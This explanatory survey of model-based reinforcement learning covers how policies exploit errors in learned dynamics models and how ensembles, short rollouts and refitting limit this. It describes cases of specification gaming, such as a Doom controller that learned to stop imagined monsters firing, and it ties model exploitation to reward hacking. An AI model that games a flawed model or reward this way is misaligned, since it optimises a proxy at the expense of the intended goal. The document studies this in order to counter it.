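A dynamics model trains on next states that the agent observed, so its errors, unlike a critic's, can't enter its own training targets and grow there. They do accumulate in a rollout, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that training on such rollouts also passes the model's errors on to the policy and its value estimates.

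*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives an example in which a learned model of a maze lets the agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in 3 steps instead of 7. A policy trained on this model to reach the goal quickly will use the false gap. If the model instead predicts a wall where there is a passage, the policy avoids the passage and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. The policy therefore mostly encounters errors that make a plan look better than it is.

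### A game in which the monsters stop firing

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned imitation of a scenario from the video game Doom. The player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

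They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into a short list of numbers, and a second learned to predict the next list and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely on these predictions and tested it in the real game. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the controller by trying many variants and favouring those that survived longest, so it never used the model's gradients.

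In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all in some episodes. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball disappear, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber note that the model was approximate and got even the number of monsters wrong. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state as an input, much like a player with access to the game engine's memory. This made it easier to find movements that manipulated the predictions.

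To counter this exploitation, they made the model's predictions more random by raising its temperature setting. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one over 100 episodes of the real game, where random play scores about 210.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
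| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures were nearly perfect in the model but slightly worse than random play in the game. They could have produced this gap without finding an exploit. According to *World Models* (2018), a longer version of the paper, the monsters at temperature 0.1 never fire, whatever the player does, because the model never switches to predicting the kind of outcome in which a fireball appears. At temperature 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller did better in the game than in training. The improvement from 868 to 1,092 is about three standard errors, but those standard errors account only for variation between episodes, not between repeated training runs.

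This experiment is the most extreme case of a model lagging behind its policy. The model trained only on the original random play, so its errors remained however long the policy trained.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour, lists this case among exploits of an environment rather than of a reward. The reward was survival time, which the researchers did want to maximise, but the learned model wrongly predicted the consequences of the player's movements.

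### How far a model error can distort the return

According to the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, if a model's predictions are nearly right for every state and action, then every policy's return in the model is close to its return in reality.

Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model gets them exactly right. Let δ be the model's largest error for any state and action, measured as the share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states. If V is a policy's return in reality and V̂ its return in the model, then for every policy and starting state

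|V − V̂| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

If the model's rewards can also be wrong by up to ε, the bound grows by ε/(1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because a wrong prediction can occur at any step and can affect all the reward that follows. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 99, which guarantees almost nothing because no return can exceed 100.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this bound overcounts. Once the model's predictions and reality have parted, they can't part again, so the error can't keep accumulating at the same rate. With exact rewards, their version is

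|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step while upright and nothing after a fall, with a discount factor of 0.99. It has a 1% chance of falling at each step, but the model predicts that it never falls. The model therefore predicts a return of 100, when the true value is about 50.3. The difference of 49.7 equals the upper bound on the error for these numbers, so no smaller bound is possible.

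The guarantee is weaker still for a policy that is optimal in the model. Compared with the truly best policy, it can lose

(the amount by which the model underrates the best policy) + (the amount by which it overrates its own favourite)

Exploitation is the second part of the loss. Each part can be as large as the bound, so the total loss can reach 99.5 out of 100. Guaranteeing a loss below 2 would require δ to be about 0.0001.

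This form of the lemma gives no useful guarantee for a robot like the hopper. The simulator moves the robot to one exact next state, so even a tiny error in a single predicted state puts all the probability in the wrong place and makes δ equal 1. Lobel and Parr mention related work by Asadi and colleagues (2018) on models whose predictions change smoothly with the state.

### Why a low average error is not enough

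The lemma depends on the model's largest error, but training reduces the average error over the data. Suppose one in 1,000 steps in the data comes from a region where the model is completely wrong (an error of 1), and the model is perfect elsewhere. Its average error is 0.001. A new policy that spends half its time in that region encounters an average error of 0.5, which is 500 times as large. If the data contained no steps from that region, the average would not include the model's error there at all.

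The guarantee in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) requires that some model achieve a low training error and that the data come from a good exploration distribution, meaning roughly that they cover the states a good policy would visit.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example with four regions. From region 1, one action leads to region 2 and on to region 4, where every step earns 1 point. Another action leads from region 1 to region 3, where every step loses points. The policy that collects the data hardly ever takes this second action, so region 3 has almost no influence on the model's training. The model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 in part of region 3. If one recorded step in 10,000 came from there, an error of about 20 would add only 0.002 to the model's average error. The best policy according to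 the model therefore always goes to region 3, and in reality it does worse than the policy that collected the data.

In another of their examples, the model treats two states as the same because the old policy earns nearly the same in both. The difference between the states starts to matter only when the policy changes. Suppose the agent reaches one state 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and a new action earns 2 points in the common state but loses 20 in the rare one. An agent that has seen only the gain will switch to the new action in both states and lose an average of 0.2 points.

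Delgrange and colleagues slow the policy down. Each update can multiply an action's probability by a factor between 2 − C and C, where C is between 1 and 2. At C = 1.5, an action with a probability of 0.001 needs at least 16 updates to pass 0.5. Their algorithm trains on data from the current policy, so the harmful region has time to appear in the data before the policy commits to it. They proved that if the model's losses on current data are small and the policy stays within these limits, a policy improvement measured in the model carries over to the real environment, up to a controlled error. On 57 Atari games, the algorithm matched or beat strong alternatives.

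### Several models instead of one

*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) studied exploitation in simulated robots, under its older name, model bias. It began with the standard approach, which repeats three steps: collect data with the current policy, fit one neural network to predict the robot's movements, and train the policy in that network until the policy stops improving. The algorithm was given the true reward function, so the policy could exploit only errors in the predicted movements.

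When a policy was trained in a single learned model of Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot task, its predicted return had risen by the end of each round of policy training, but its real return had fallen. The usual checks against overfitting don't prevent this because they test the model on held-out data from the same source as its training data, and policy training leads to states where both kinds of data are scarce.

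The policy could also change a lot between refits. On most tasks, each round added 3,000 real steps, but each policy update used 50,000 simulated steps.

The ME-TRPO algorithm replaces the single model with an ensemble of several networks trained on the same data. The networks differ only in their initial weights and the order in which they see the data, so their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. At each step of a rollout, the algorithm picks one network at random to predict the next state. If one network in five predicts a value of 300 for the hopper's hard push and the other four correctly predict 55, the push is worth 104 on average. The policy then has less incentive to exploit the error, but the error remains.

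The ensemble also determines when policy training stops. After every five updates, the algorithm computes the policy's return in each model, and training continues while the policy improves in more than 70% of them, or at least four if there are five models. If the policy keeps failing this test for 25 updates, the algorithm goes back to collecting real data.

Kurutach and colleagues tested these choices separately:

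- Performance kept improving as they increased the ensemble from one model to 5, 10 and 20, with the clearest gains on HalfCheetah and Ant.
- Picking a random model at each step was the most reliable way to combine five models. Using the mean or median prediction did not prevent overfitting, and on HalfCheetah performance fell in later rounds. Keeping one model for a whole episode also left room for exploitation.
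- Stopping after a fixed number of updates worked well if the number was right, but the designer had to find that number. The ensemble test performed well across tasks without this tuning.
- With a single model, following its slopes through the whole rollout was less stable than treating it only as a simulator and weighting sampled actions by their results. The network had trained to predict states, not slopes, which is the same weakness that DDPG's critic has.

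Kurutach and colleagues also tried stopping according to the policy's real return, which should detect exploitation perfectly, but this was not the best rule. They explain that it was too cautious, so the policy explored too little and the models got poor data. It can therefore be useful for a policy to go somewhat beyond where its model is accurate, provided that the agent soon collects real data there. Overrated actions can help a critic in the same way.

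ME-TRPO matched model-free algorithms on six tasks with about a hundredth of the data, but that result reflects the whole algorithm, not just the ensemble. An ensemble can miss errors that all its networks share, and so can the stopping test, which relies on the same networks. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends limiting policy updates to places where the model has enough support, but warns that such a check doesn't show that the policy performs better in reality.

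### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a model can be imperfect and still safe to optimise against. It defines exploitation as a reversed ranking of two policies. Let J be a policy's return in reality and Ĵ its return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The definition depends on how the model ranks policies, not on how large its errors are. A model that underestimates every return by half is very inaccurate, but it still ranks the policies in the correct order.

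The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains some policy and all policies close enough to it. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless the policies rank in the same order in the model and in reality, or all have the same return in one of the two. Restricting training to good policies does not help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose return is within any given distance of the best. It also holds for nearly deterministic policies.

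The proof compares the direction of policy change that raises the real return fastest with the direction that raises the model's return fastest. If the two directions differ anywhere, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, which produces a reversed pair. If they agree everywhere, the two rankings are identical. This second part is harder to prove and uses the fact that a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities.

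A reversal can exist without training finding it. In the earlier example of a policy with two parameters, the true slopes were 3 and 0 and the estimated slopes were 3 and 4. Raising the first parameter and lowering the second by the same small amount is a reversal, because it improves the true return and lowers the estimate. But an actor that follows the estimated slope still improves the true return. A reversal exists whenever the true and estimated slopes point in different directions, but following the estimated slope does immediate harm only when those directions are more than 90 degrees apart.

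The policy's starting point can also affect whether training in the model improves the real return. In one of the paper's examples, a policy has a single parameter, the probability of choosing one of two actions. As this probability increases, the real return always rises, but the return in the model falls until the probability reaches about 0.3 and then rises. A policy that increases the model's return in small steps therefore gets worse in reality if it starts below 0.3 and better if it starts above.

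The paper builds on work by Skalse and colleagues (2022) on reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on a flawed reward function while doing worse on the intended one. Every case of model exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking. Given a reversed pair, we can construct a flawed reward that gives positive reward to whatever π′ does more often than π in the real environment and negative reward to whatever it does less often. This reward favours π′, although π is really better. The construction starts from a known pair of policies, so it isn't a practical way to convert a model's errors into reward errors in advance.

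The correspondence doesn't hold in reverse. Suppose the intended reward is positive only for action 1 and the flawed reward is positive only for action 2. The two rewards rank "always action 1" and "always action 2" in opposite orders, but a policy can't exploit any dynamics model here because the next state doesn't affect the return.

The two problems also differ when the number of policies is finite. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, there is always an imperfect substitute that never reverses the ranking of two policies. The 2026 paper shows that the same conditions do not guarantee this for dynamics models. Its counterexample is harmless, however, because every possible model ranks the task's three policies correctly, so no model with a different ranking exists.

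### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore calls a model ε-exploitable only if reality prefers π by more than ε and the model prefers π′ by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 and δ defined as in the simulation lemma, it proves that this cannot happen if

1/(1 − γ) ≤ H, where H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count towards the return. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 20 and H is 11. If a model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at any step, reversals larger than 1 point are guaranteed not to occur only if γ is at most about 0.91. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and the same guarantee requires δ to be about 0.0001.

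The theorem follows from Lobel and Parr's bound. For a reversal of more than ε in both directions, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. This is impossible if the bound is no larger than ε. The guarantee can't be improved in general, because a two-state example reaches the limit exactly. In that example, one action keeps the agent in the rewarding state, the other risks leaving it for good, and the model confuses the two.

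Most models with the same δ are less harmful. In the paper's three-state examples, with γ = 0.9, the largest reversal for a model with δ = 0.81 was 0.66, while the theorem allowed up to 8.79. Another model had a smaller δ of 0.64 but a much larger reversal, 4.35. The harm depends on which predictions are wrong as well as how wrong they are. The theorem covers only finite numbers of states and actions, so it doesn't apply directly to the hopper.

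Trained agents don't always show signs of exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and real returns for an algorithm that uses a learned model to plan its actions. When the task was to swing up a two-link pendulum, the differences were small across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests they were small because the algorithm predicted only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. It acknowledges that the models for other tasks may be less accurate.

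The safe horizon limits the discount factor, not the length of a rollout, so staying within it can change the task. At a horizon of 11 steps, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than a ten-thousandth of an immediate one, so a hopper would have almost no reason to avoid a fall 0.8 seconds ahead. The algorithm MBPO still gives weight to distant rewards. It shortens the rollouts instead, and starts each one from a state the agent actually visited.

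## How far do short rollouts limit the damage?

Short rollouts stop a model's errors from building up over many predicted steps. They don't prevent errors in the first predicted step, and they still rely on the critic to estimate all the reward after the last predicted step. These limits mattered little on the tasks where researchers first tried short rollouts, but on a second set of tasks even one-step rollouts often made training fail.

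### Branched rollouts

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO). Earlier algorithms, such as ME-TRPO (Kurutach and colleagues), began each rollout at the start of an episode, so a policy could practise the hopper's 600th step only after 599 predicted ones. MBPO starts from a state the robot really visited and runs the current policy in the model for k steps. Janner and colleagues call this a branched rollout. With k = 1 it resembles Dyna, which Sutton published in 1990, and researchers still call such algorithms Dyna-style.

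After each real step, MBPO runs 400 rollouts from states in the replay buffer and stores the simulated steps in a second buffer. It then updates SAC's actor and critic 20 to 40 times on the simulated steps. Every 1,000 real steps, it refits the model, an ensemble of seven networks that predict both the next state and the reward. Unlike the replay buffer, the simulated steps provide results for the current policy's own actions.

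The critic still has to estimate the return after the rollout ends. For example, a one-step rollout that starts with the hopper's hard push ends long before the fall, so the critic's estimate supplies the rest of the training target. If the critic overestimates the value of the state after the push, the target is too high even when the model's prediction is correct.

### The rollout length that the theory supports

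Janner and colleagues wanted a guarantee that a policy which improves in the model also improves in reality. Their bounds use two quantities:

- ε_m is the model's average error in the states that the data-collecting policy visits, measured as the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong outcomes.
- ε_π is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, in any state, since it collected the data.

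Let η be the policy's real return, η̂ its return in the model and r_max the largest possible reward. For full-length rollouts, the first theorem is

η ≥ η̂ − 2γ r_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² − 4 r_max ε_π/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1, ε_m = 0.02 and ε_π = 0.05, the amount subtracted is 2,396. No return can exceed 100 with these values, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

The second theorem covers branched rollouts. It compares η with the return of a run that follows the old policy in the real environment and then switches to the new policy in the model for k steps. After collecting terms, the real return can fall short of this branched return by at most 2r_max times

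γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + 2ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)

A longer rollout shrinks the first term, because less depends on the old policy, and enlarges the last, because the model's errors accumulate. But each extra step lowers the first term by γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) and raises the last by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ), which is always more. As Janner and colleagues admit, the bound taken literally is therefore best at k = 0, with no model at all. That is no use for improving the policy, because the branched return is then the old policy's return.

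The 2ε_π in the last term comes from a worst-case assumption about how badly the model does once the policy has changed. To check it, Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy without refitting the model, and measured the model's error along the way. The error rose as the policy moved away, but it rose more slowly when the model had trained on more data. Their third theorem therefore uses the model's error under the new policy, ε_m′. The paper writes the bound with three terms, but the first two add up to one, which leaves 2r_max times

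γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m′/(1 − γ)

Going from k to k + 1 steps now helps whenever γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m′. One model step therefore beats none exactly when ε_m′ is below ε_π. The table gives the best k for γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.05.

| Model error under the new policy | Best k | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or more | 0 | 500 |
| 0.04 | 23 | 489 |
| 0.02 | 92 | 382 |
| 0.01 | 161 | 260 |

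Janner and colleagues approximate ε_m′ as ε_m + gε_π, where g is the rate at which the model's error grows as the policy changes. With ε_m = 0.02 and g = 0.4, ε_m′ is 0.04 and the best rollout length is 23 steps. If g is 1 or more, the bound doesn't justify even one model step, however accurate the model is on its training data.

The model is worth using when the policy has changed a lot since the data were collected, provided that the model's error has grown less than the policy has moved. If the policy has hardly changed, the old data still describe it well and the model mostly adds error.

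The theorem is a poor guide to choosing the rollout length k. At ε_m′ = 0.04, the best k lowers the bound on the shortfall only from 1,000 to 978, on a task where the maximum return is 100. In a deterministic simulator, the theorem's measure of model error has the same weakness as the simulation lemma's. The theorem also omits the critic, although MBPO's targets depend on one at every step.

### Results on the original tasks

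MBPO learned much faster than model-free algorithms on simulated robot tasks from OpenAI Gym. On Ant, it needed 300,000 real steps to match SAC's performance at 3 million. On Hopper, it needed about 105,000 steps, or 14 minutes of simulated time.

Extra updates alone did not explain MBPO's gain. When Janner and colleagues gave SAC as many updates per step as MBPO but no simulated data, it learned only slightly faster than usual.

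Janner and colleagues also varied the rollout length, k, on Hopper. The best schedule kept k at 1 for the first 20,000 real steps, then raised it steadily to 15 at 100,000 steps, by which time the model had much more data. Keeping k at 1 throughout preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results, even though they judged the model accurate enough for that length, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning.

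Janner and colleagues looked for model exploitation by comparing a trained hopper's return in the model with its return in the simulator. The two were highly correlated. Across tasks, returns tended to be lower in the model than in the simulator, which is the opposite of what exploitation would produce. They concluded that a policy may not exploit its model at all if the rollouts are short enough.

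That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the comparison tested, because MBPO also refits its model regularly and uses an ensemble. Both reduce exploitation, and the comparison did not separate their effects from that of rollout length. A trained policy's returns also can't show whether the policy exploited the model earlier in training and then recovered.

### Tasks on which one step was too many

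*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) tested MBPO with k = 1 on Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, which have similar tasks and use the same physics engine. On six Gym tasks, MBPO matched or beat SAC, the algorithm it is built on. On six of 15 Control Suite tasks, it never improved on a randomly initialised policy, although SAC with the same settings learned all six. On the other nine, it learned more slowly than SAC or about as fast.

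ALM, a Dyna-style algorithm built on DDPG, failed on the same six tasks as MBPO, and did well on them once Barkley and Fridovich-Keil stopped training its actor on simulated data. But they note that DreamerV3, which also learns from simulated experience, does very well on the Control Suite, so the problem doesn't affect every such algorithm.

These rollouts were only one step long, so compounding error can't explain the results. The model was already wrong at the first step. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil divided the size of its error by the size of the correct answer, so a model that always predicted zero would score 100%. The error settled well below 25% on the Gym tasks, above 100% on the Control Suite's hopper tasks, and above 25% on the other failed tasks.

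These measurements came from the replay buffer, the same data that the model had trained on, so the errors were not confined to unfamiliar states that a new policy had just reached. Refitting the model more often or changing its size, learning rate or amount of training produced no consistent improvement across 441 runs with 174 combinations of settings. The best run reached a return of 93 on the task of keeping the hopper upright and then collapsed, while SAC averaged 300 after the same number of steps.

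MBPO normally uses 95% simulated data. Lowering that proportion raised returns, but on a task where a humanoid robot must stand up, even a small amount of simulated data severely hurt performance. In MAD-TD, by contrast, Voelcker and colleagues found that 5% simulated data made training more stable on the dog tasks. Whether simulated data help therefore depends on the quality of the model as well as the amount of data.

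Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which made every one-step rollout correct. MBPO improved on tasks where it had failed completely, so model error had been a large part of the problem. But on four of the six tasks tested, it did not consistently learn faster than SAC, which means something else was also limiting it.

One possible cause was the large number of updates per step, which can damage the actor and critic. Resetting these networks every 20,000 steps improved MBPO on three tasks. On two of them, both with a four-legged robot, MBPO with resets beat ordinary SAC by a wide margin. But SAC with the same resets did better still. Layer normalisation made the critic's estimates less extreme, but MBPO still did not consistently beat SAC.

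### Two faults in the model's training

In a second paper, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) looked for the cause of the model's errors. They trained MBPO's model on replay buffers from successful SAC runs, revealing the data gradually, as in online learning. They did not use MBPO's own actor and critic, so these could not have caused any errors that appeared.

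The model still predicted rewards close to zero on the humanoid standing task, although the buffer contained much higher ones. The cause was a difference in scale between rewards and changes in the robot's state. A single network predicts both, and its training loss adds up the errors in the reward and in every part of the state. Control Suite rewards lie between 0 and 1, while some parts of the state change by much larger amounts. With a squared-error loss, for example, an error of 5 in a velocity adds 25 to the loss, while predicting a reward of 0 when the true reward is 0.5 adds only 0.25. Training therefore does little to correct the reward predictions.

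Because 95% of the critic's training data came from this model, the false rewards outweighed the real ones. In many of the failed tasks, the critic's estimates stayed near zero or fell as low as about −100 million, although no return on these tasks can be negative. Policies usually exploit errors by pursuing falsely high values, but here the actor had none to pursue because the model made good behaviour look worthless.

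The second fault was that the model predicted the change in the state rather than the next state. This is common practice because most parts of a robot's state change little from one step to the next, but on the humanoid task it made the predictions much more uncertain.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil addressed each fault with a simple change. They rescaled the rewards and the states separately to a standard range, and had the model predict the next state directly. Neither change was enough by itself, but together they let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where MBPO had failed (the second paper lists one more failure than the first). MBPO did as well as before on Gym.

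These were lasting errors in the model. SAC's data already contained the correct rewards, but the model's predictions stayed wrong after further training on them under the same objective. Slowing the policy or shortening the rollout would not have corrected the predictions.

Filtering out uncertain predictions did not solve the problem either. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried two variants of MBPO on the humanoid standing task. M2AC keeps the half of the simulated steps on which the ensemble's predictions differ least, and lowers their rewards according to the remaining difference. MACURA can reject every simulated step if the predictions differ too much. Both variants failed with the original model and learned with the repaired one. Networks that share a training fault can make the same wrong prediction, and lowering a reward that is already too low increases the error. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil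 did not tune either variant extensively for this test, so better settings might have helped somewhat.

The two remaining failures were the Control Suite's hopper tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suspect the robot's contact sensor, because its reading jumps when the foot touches the ground and the model's smooth bell curves represent such jumps badly. Without the sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC at standing but not at hopping. The sensor can't be the whole explanation, because MBPO still fell short of SAC on the hopper when its model was the simulator itself, which predicts contact correctly.

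### Would a perfect model justify longer rollouts?

If compounding error were the only reason to keep rollouts short, a perfect model would make long ones best. Palenicek, Lutter and Peters (2022), in *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion*, tested this on five simulated control tasks, including Hopper. Value expansion uses a model differently from MBPO. It starts from a real step and uses H model steps to compute a better target for the critic:

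r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴr_H + γᴴ⁺¹Q(s_{H+1}, a_{H+1})

Here r₀ is the real reward, the later rewards come from the model, and the critic estimates only what follows.

When the simulator served as the model, longer rollouts noticeably sped up learning on most tasks up to 5 or 10 steps, after which the gains levelled off. At 30 steps, performance was slightly worse on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. With a learned model, long rollouts greatly harmed performance on Hopper and HalfCheetah, which Palenicek and colleagues attribute to compounding error.

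Their larger follow-up, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024), weakens that explanation. It repeated the comparison with nine runs per setting and found that learned and perfect models often gave very similar results. No version improved when rollouts were extended beyond five steps. When the model was used only to improve the critic's targets, a perfect model raised final performance by at most about 20% over SAC. Retrace, which uses recorded real steps and no model, performed about as well as the learned model and ran up to 15 times faster.

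Palenicek and colleagues then looked for the cause of the plateau. The average target hardly changed with rollout length, which suggests that the critic's estimates were accurate on average for the recorded actions. Longer rollouts made individual targets far noisier, but removing that noise didn't restore the gains. Changing the discount factor on a pendulum task made no difference either.

Long rollouts caused a separate problem when the actor learned from gradients backpropagated through every predicted step. These gradients can grow at each step until the actor's updates become useless. On HalfCheetah, this happened with rollouts of 3 or more steps in the simulator and 20 or more in the less accurate learned model, so greater accuracy didn't prevent the problem.

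This study left out Dyna-style algorithms such as MBPO on the grounds that they clearly benefit from a perfect model. The simulator test in *Stealing That Free Lunch* shows that a perfect model has limited benefits for these algorithms too, at least with one-step rollouts.

### The case for long rollouts

The usual illustration of compounding error replays a fixed list of actions, whereas a policy sees each predicted state and responds to it. Janner and colleagues, for example, recorded a 450-step hop and ran the same actions through the model 1,000 times. The predictions drifted apart until the hopping motion was no longer recognisable.

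*Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (Wissmann, Hein and colleagues, 2024) shows, for a cart balancing a pole, that a model's error over a long rollout depends on how the actions are chosen. When the actions were fixed in advance, even the best model drifted away from the true movement within a few hundred steps. When a policy chose each action from the predicted state, the error stayed small for every model except one that had barely been trained.

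Suppose the model adds an error of 0.01 at every step. If the robot's motion magnifies existing errors by 10% per step, the total error after 100 steps is about 1,378. If the policy's reactions shrink them by 10% per step instead, the total never exceeds 0.1. A policy that keeps a pole upright shrinks errors because it corrects any tilt, including one that exists only in the model.

Wissmann and colleagues also used 1,000-step model rollouts to estimate how much reward a policy would earn. The model had trained on only 20,000 steps of random actions, in which the pole fell after about 22 steps on average. Its estimates had a typical error of 3.9, and returns could not exceed 100. A critic that bootstrapped from the same data had an error of 26.1. A network of the same size reached an error of 6.4 when it trained on the rollout estimates, so most of the difference came from bootstrapping,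 not the critic's size.

In a further test, the rollout estimates guided learning. The policy balanced the pole perfectly after 23% of the training rounds, compared with 4% for ordinary Q-learning, although each round took considerably longer.

Reacting to predicted states keeps errors small when the policy's goal is to return to a stable position that the model represents well, as in cart-pole balancing, which has only four state variables. This argument is weaker for a policy that benefits from the model's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller also responded to every predicted frame, and its responses stopped the imagined monsters from firing.

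Short rollouts can themselves cause overestimation. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes this "edge-of-reach" problem, which arises when an agent learns from a fixed dataset. A k-step rollout trains the critic on each state from which the policy acts, but the last predicted state is used only to compute a target. If the policy can reach a state from the data in k steps but no fewer, the critic's estimate of that state's value is used in targets but never trained. An overestimate there spreads back to earlier states even if the model is perfect, and the agent can't collect new experience to correct it.

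The paper's remedy is to use longer rollouts so that the critic's final estimate counts for less. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 95% after 5 steps but less than 1% after 500. The algorithm ends a rollout early when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold, so the length varies with the starting state.

Measurements from *Dream-MPC* also suggest that the critic can become the weak point when predictions are short. On the pendulum task, the algorithm looked 15 steps ahead, and predicted returns stayed close to real ones. On a task where a simulated dog had to run, the underlying algorithm, TD-MPC2, planned only three steps ahead and relied on its critic to estimate returns beyond that. The critic overestimated returns early in training and underestimated them at the end. One likely cause is that the planner, not the policy network, chose the actions in the training data, so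 the critic had to evaluate a different policy from the one that produced its data.

Some newer models remain usable over longer rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ordinary one-step models with a diffusion model, which predicts a whole sequence of states at once. Policies trained with the one-step models got worse as rollouts grew from 1 to 5 steps, while those trained with the diffusion model kept fairly high returns at 31 steps. However, predicting 32 states at a time was only marginally better than predicting 8. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several methods reduce compounding error but none eliminates it.

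Longer rollouts have a clearer advantage when reward comes only at the end of a task. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), robots that act on camera images and verbal instructions received a reward only if they completed the task. Within the range tested, longer rollouts produced better policies. The paper suggests this is because more of the longer rollouts reached a success that the policy could learn from. The world model needed special training to stay accurate for that long. On the longest tasks shown, a more conventional model's predictions began to go wrong after about 50 steps and were badly corrupted by step 100.

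## What does refitting on the policy's own data repair?

Refitting a learned model on the policy's real experience corrects the errors the policy has been exploiting, provided the model can represent the right answer. It does not correct errors about situations the policy avoids. Another drawback on a real robot is that the policy usually has to fail before there is anything to learn from.

### Why the exploiting policy collects the right data

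A robot running an exploiting policy in the real world goes to the places that the model overrates and records what happens there. In Bhamidipaty and colleagues' maze, the real agent walks up to the false gap in the wall, tries to pass through and stays where it is. That recorded step contradicts the prediction that the 3-step route depends on. An agent exploring at random might take a long time to try that action in that cell.

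Suppose the model has two more false gaps, one opening a 5-step route and the other a 9-step route, and each refit corrects only the step that the agent has just tried. After the first refit, the retrained policy takes the 5-step route and runs into the second wall. After the second refit, the shortest route in the model is the real one, with 7 steps. The gap on the 9-step route is still there, but a policy trained to find the shortest route won't take it. But if the model also shows a wall across a real passage that would allow a 4-step route, refitting will never correct it, because no policy trained in the model will try that passage.

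Roboticists have long refitted models on the policy's own data. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) call this data aggregation. Whenever a policy exploits the model, they collect more real data and retrain the model. They recommend this when very broad data are unavailable from the start. Their other tools against model exploitation are accounting for the model's uncertainty and keeping the policy close to the data the model was trained on.

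Ross and Bagnell showed why a single batch of data isn't enough. If an algorithm fits a model once and optimises a policy in it, the policy's cost can exceed that of any other policy by at most

planning error + H × ε × (c_new + c_ref)/2

Here ε is the model's average error on its training data, and H is a constant that grows with 1/(1 − γ)². To get c_new, divide how often the new policy visits each state-action pair by how often that pair appears in the data, and take the largest ratio. c_ref is the same ratio for the comparison policy. In the earlier example, the new policy spent half its time in a region that supplied one in 1,000 steps of the data, so c_new would be at least 500. Nobody can calculate c_new in advance, because the new policy depends on the model.

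Their method therefore collects data in rounds. In each round, half of the new data comes from the current policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's demonstrations. The algorithm then fits the model to everything collected so far. Because half of each new batch comes from the current policy, that policy can't visit any state and action more than twice as often as they appear in the batch. The guarantee no longer depends on c_new, but it still depends on the other ratio. Ross and Bagnell call this inevitable, since no algorithm can be expected to compete with policies that spend most of their time where it rarely explores. The hidden 4-step route is an example of a path that such a policy would take.

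The argument comes from online learning. Each new policy tests the model on data it hasn't seen. A no-regret method is one whose average error on these tests approaches that of the best single model for all the data. If some model fits all of that data well, the errors on the policies' own data must become small on average, however much the policies change. If no available model fits, more rounds of refitting can't fix that, just as more data didn't fix MBPO's false reward predictions on the Control Suite.

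### Policy and model as two players

*A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) describes the process as a game between two players. One adjusts the policy to maximise its return in the model, while the other adjusts the model to minimise its prediction error on the data that the policy collects in the real environment. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing alone.

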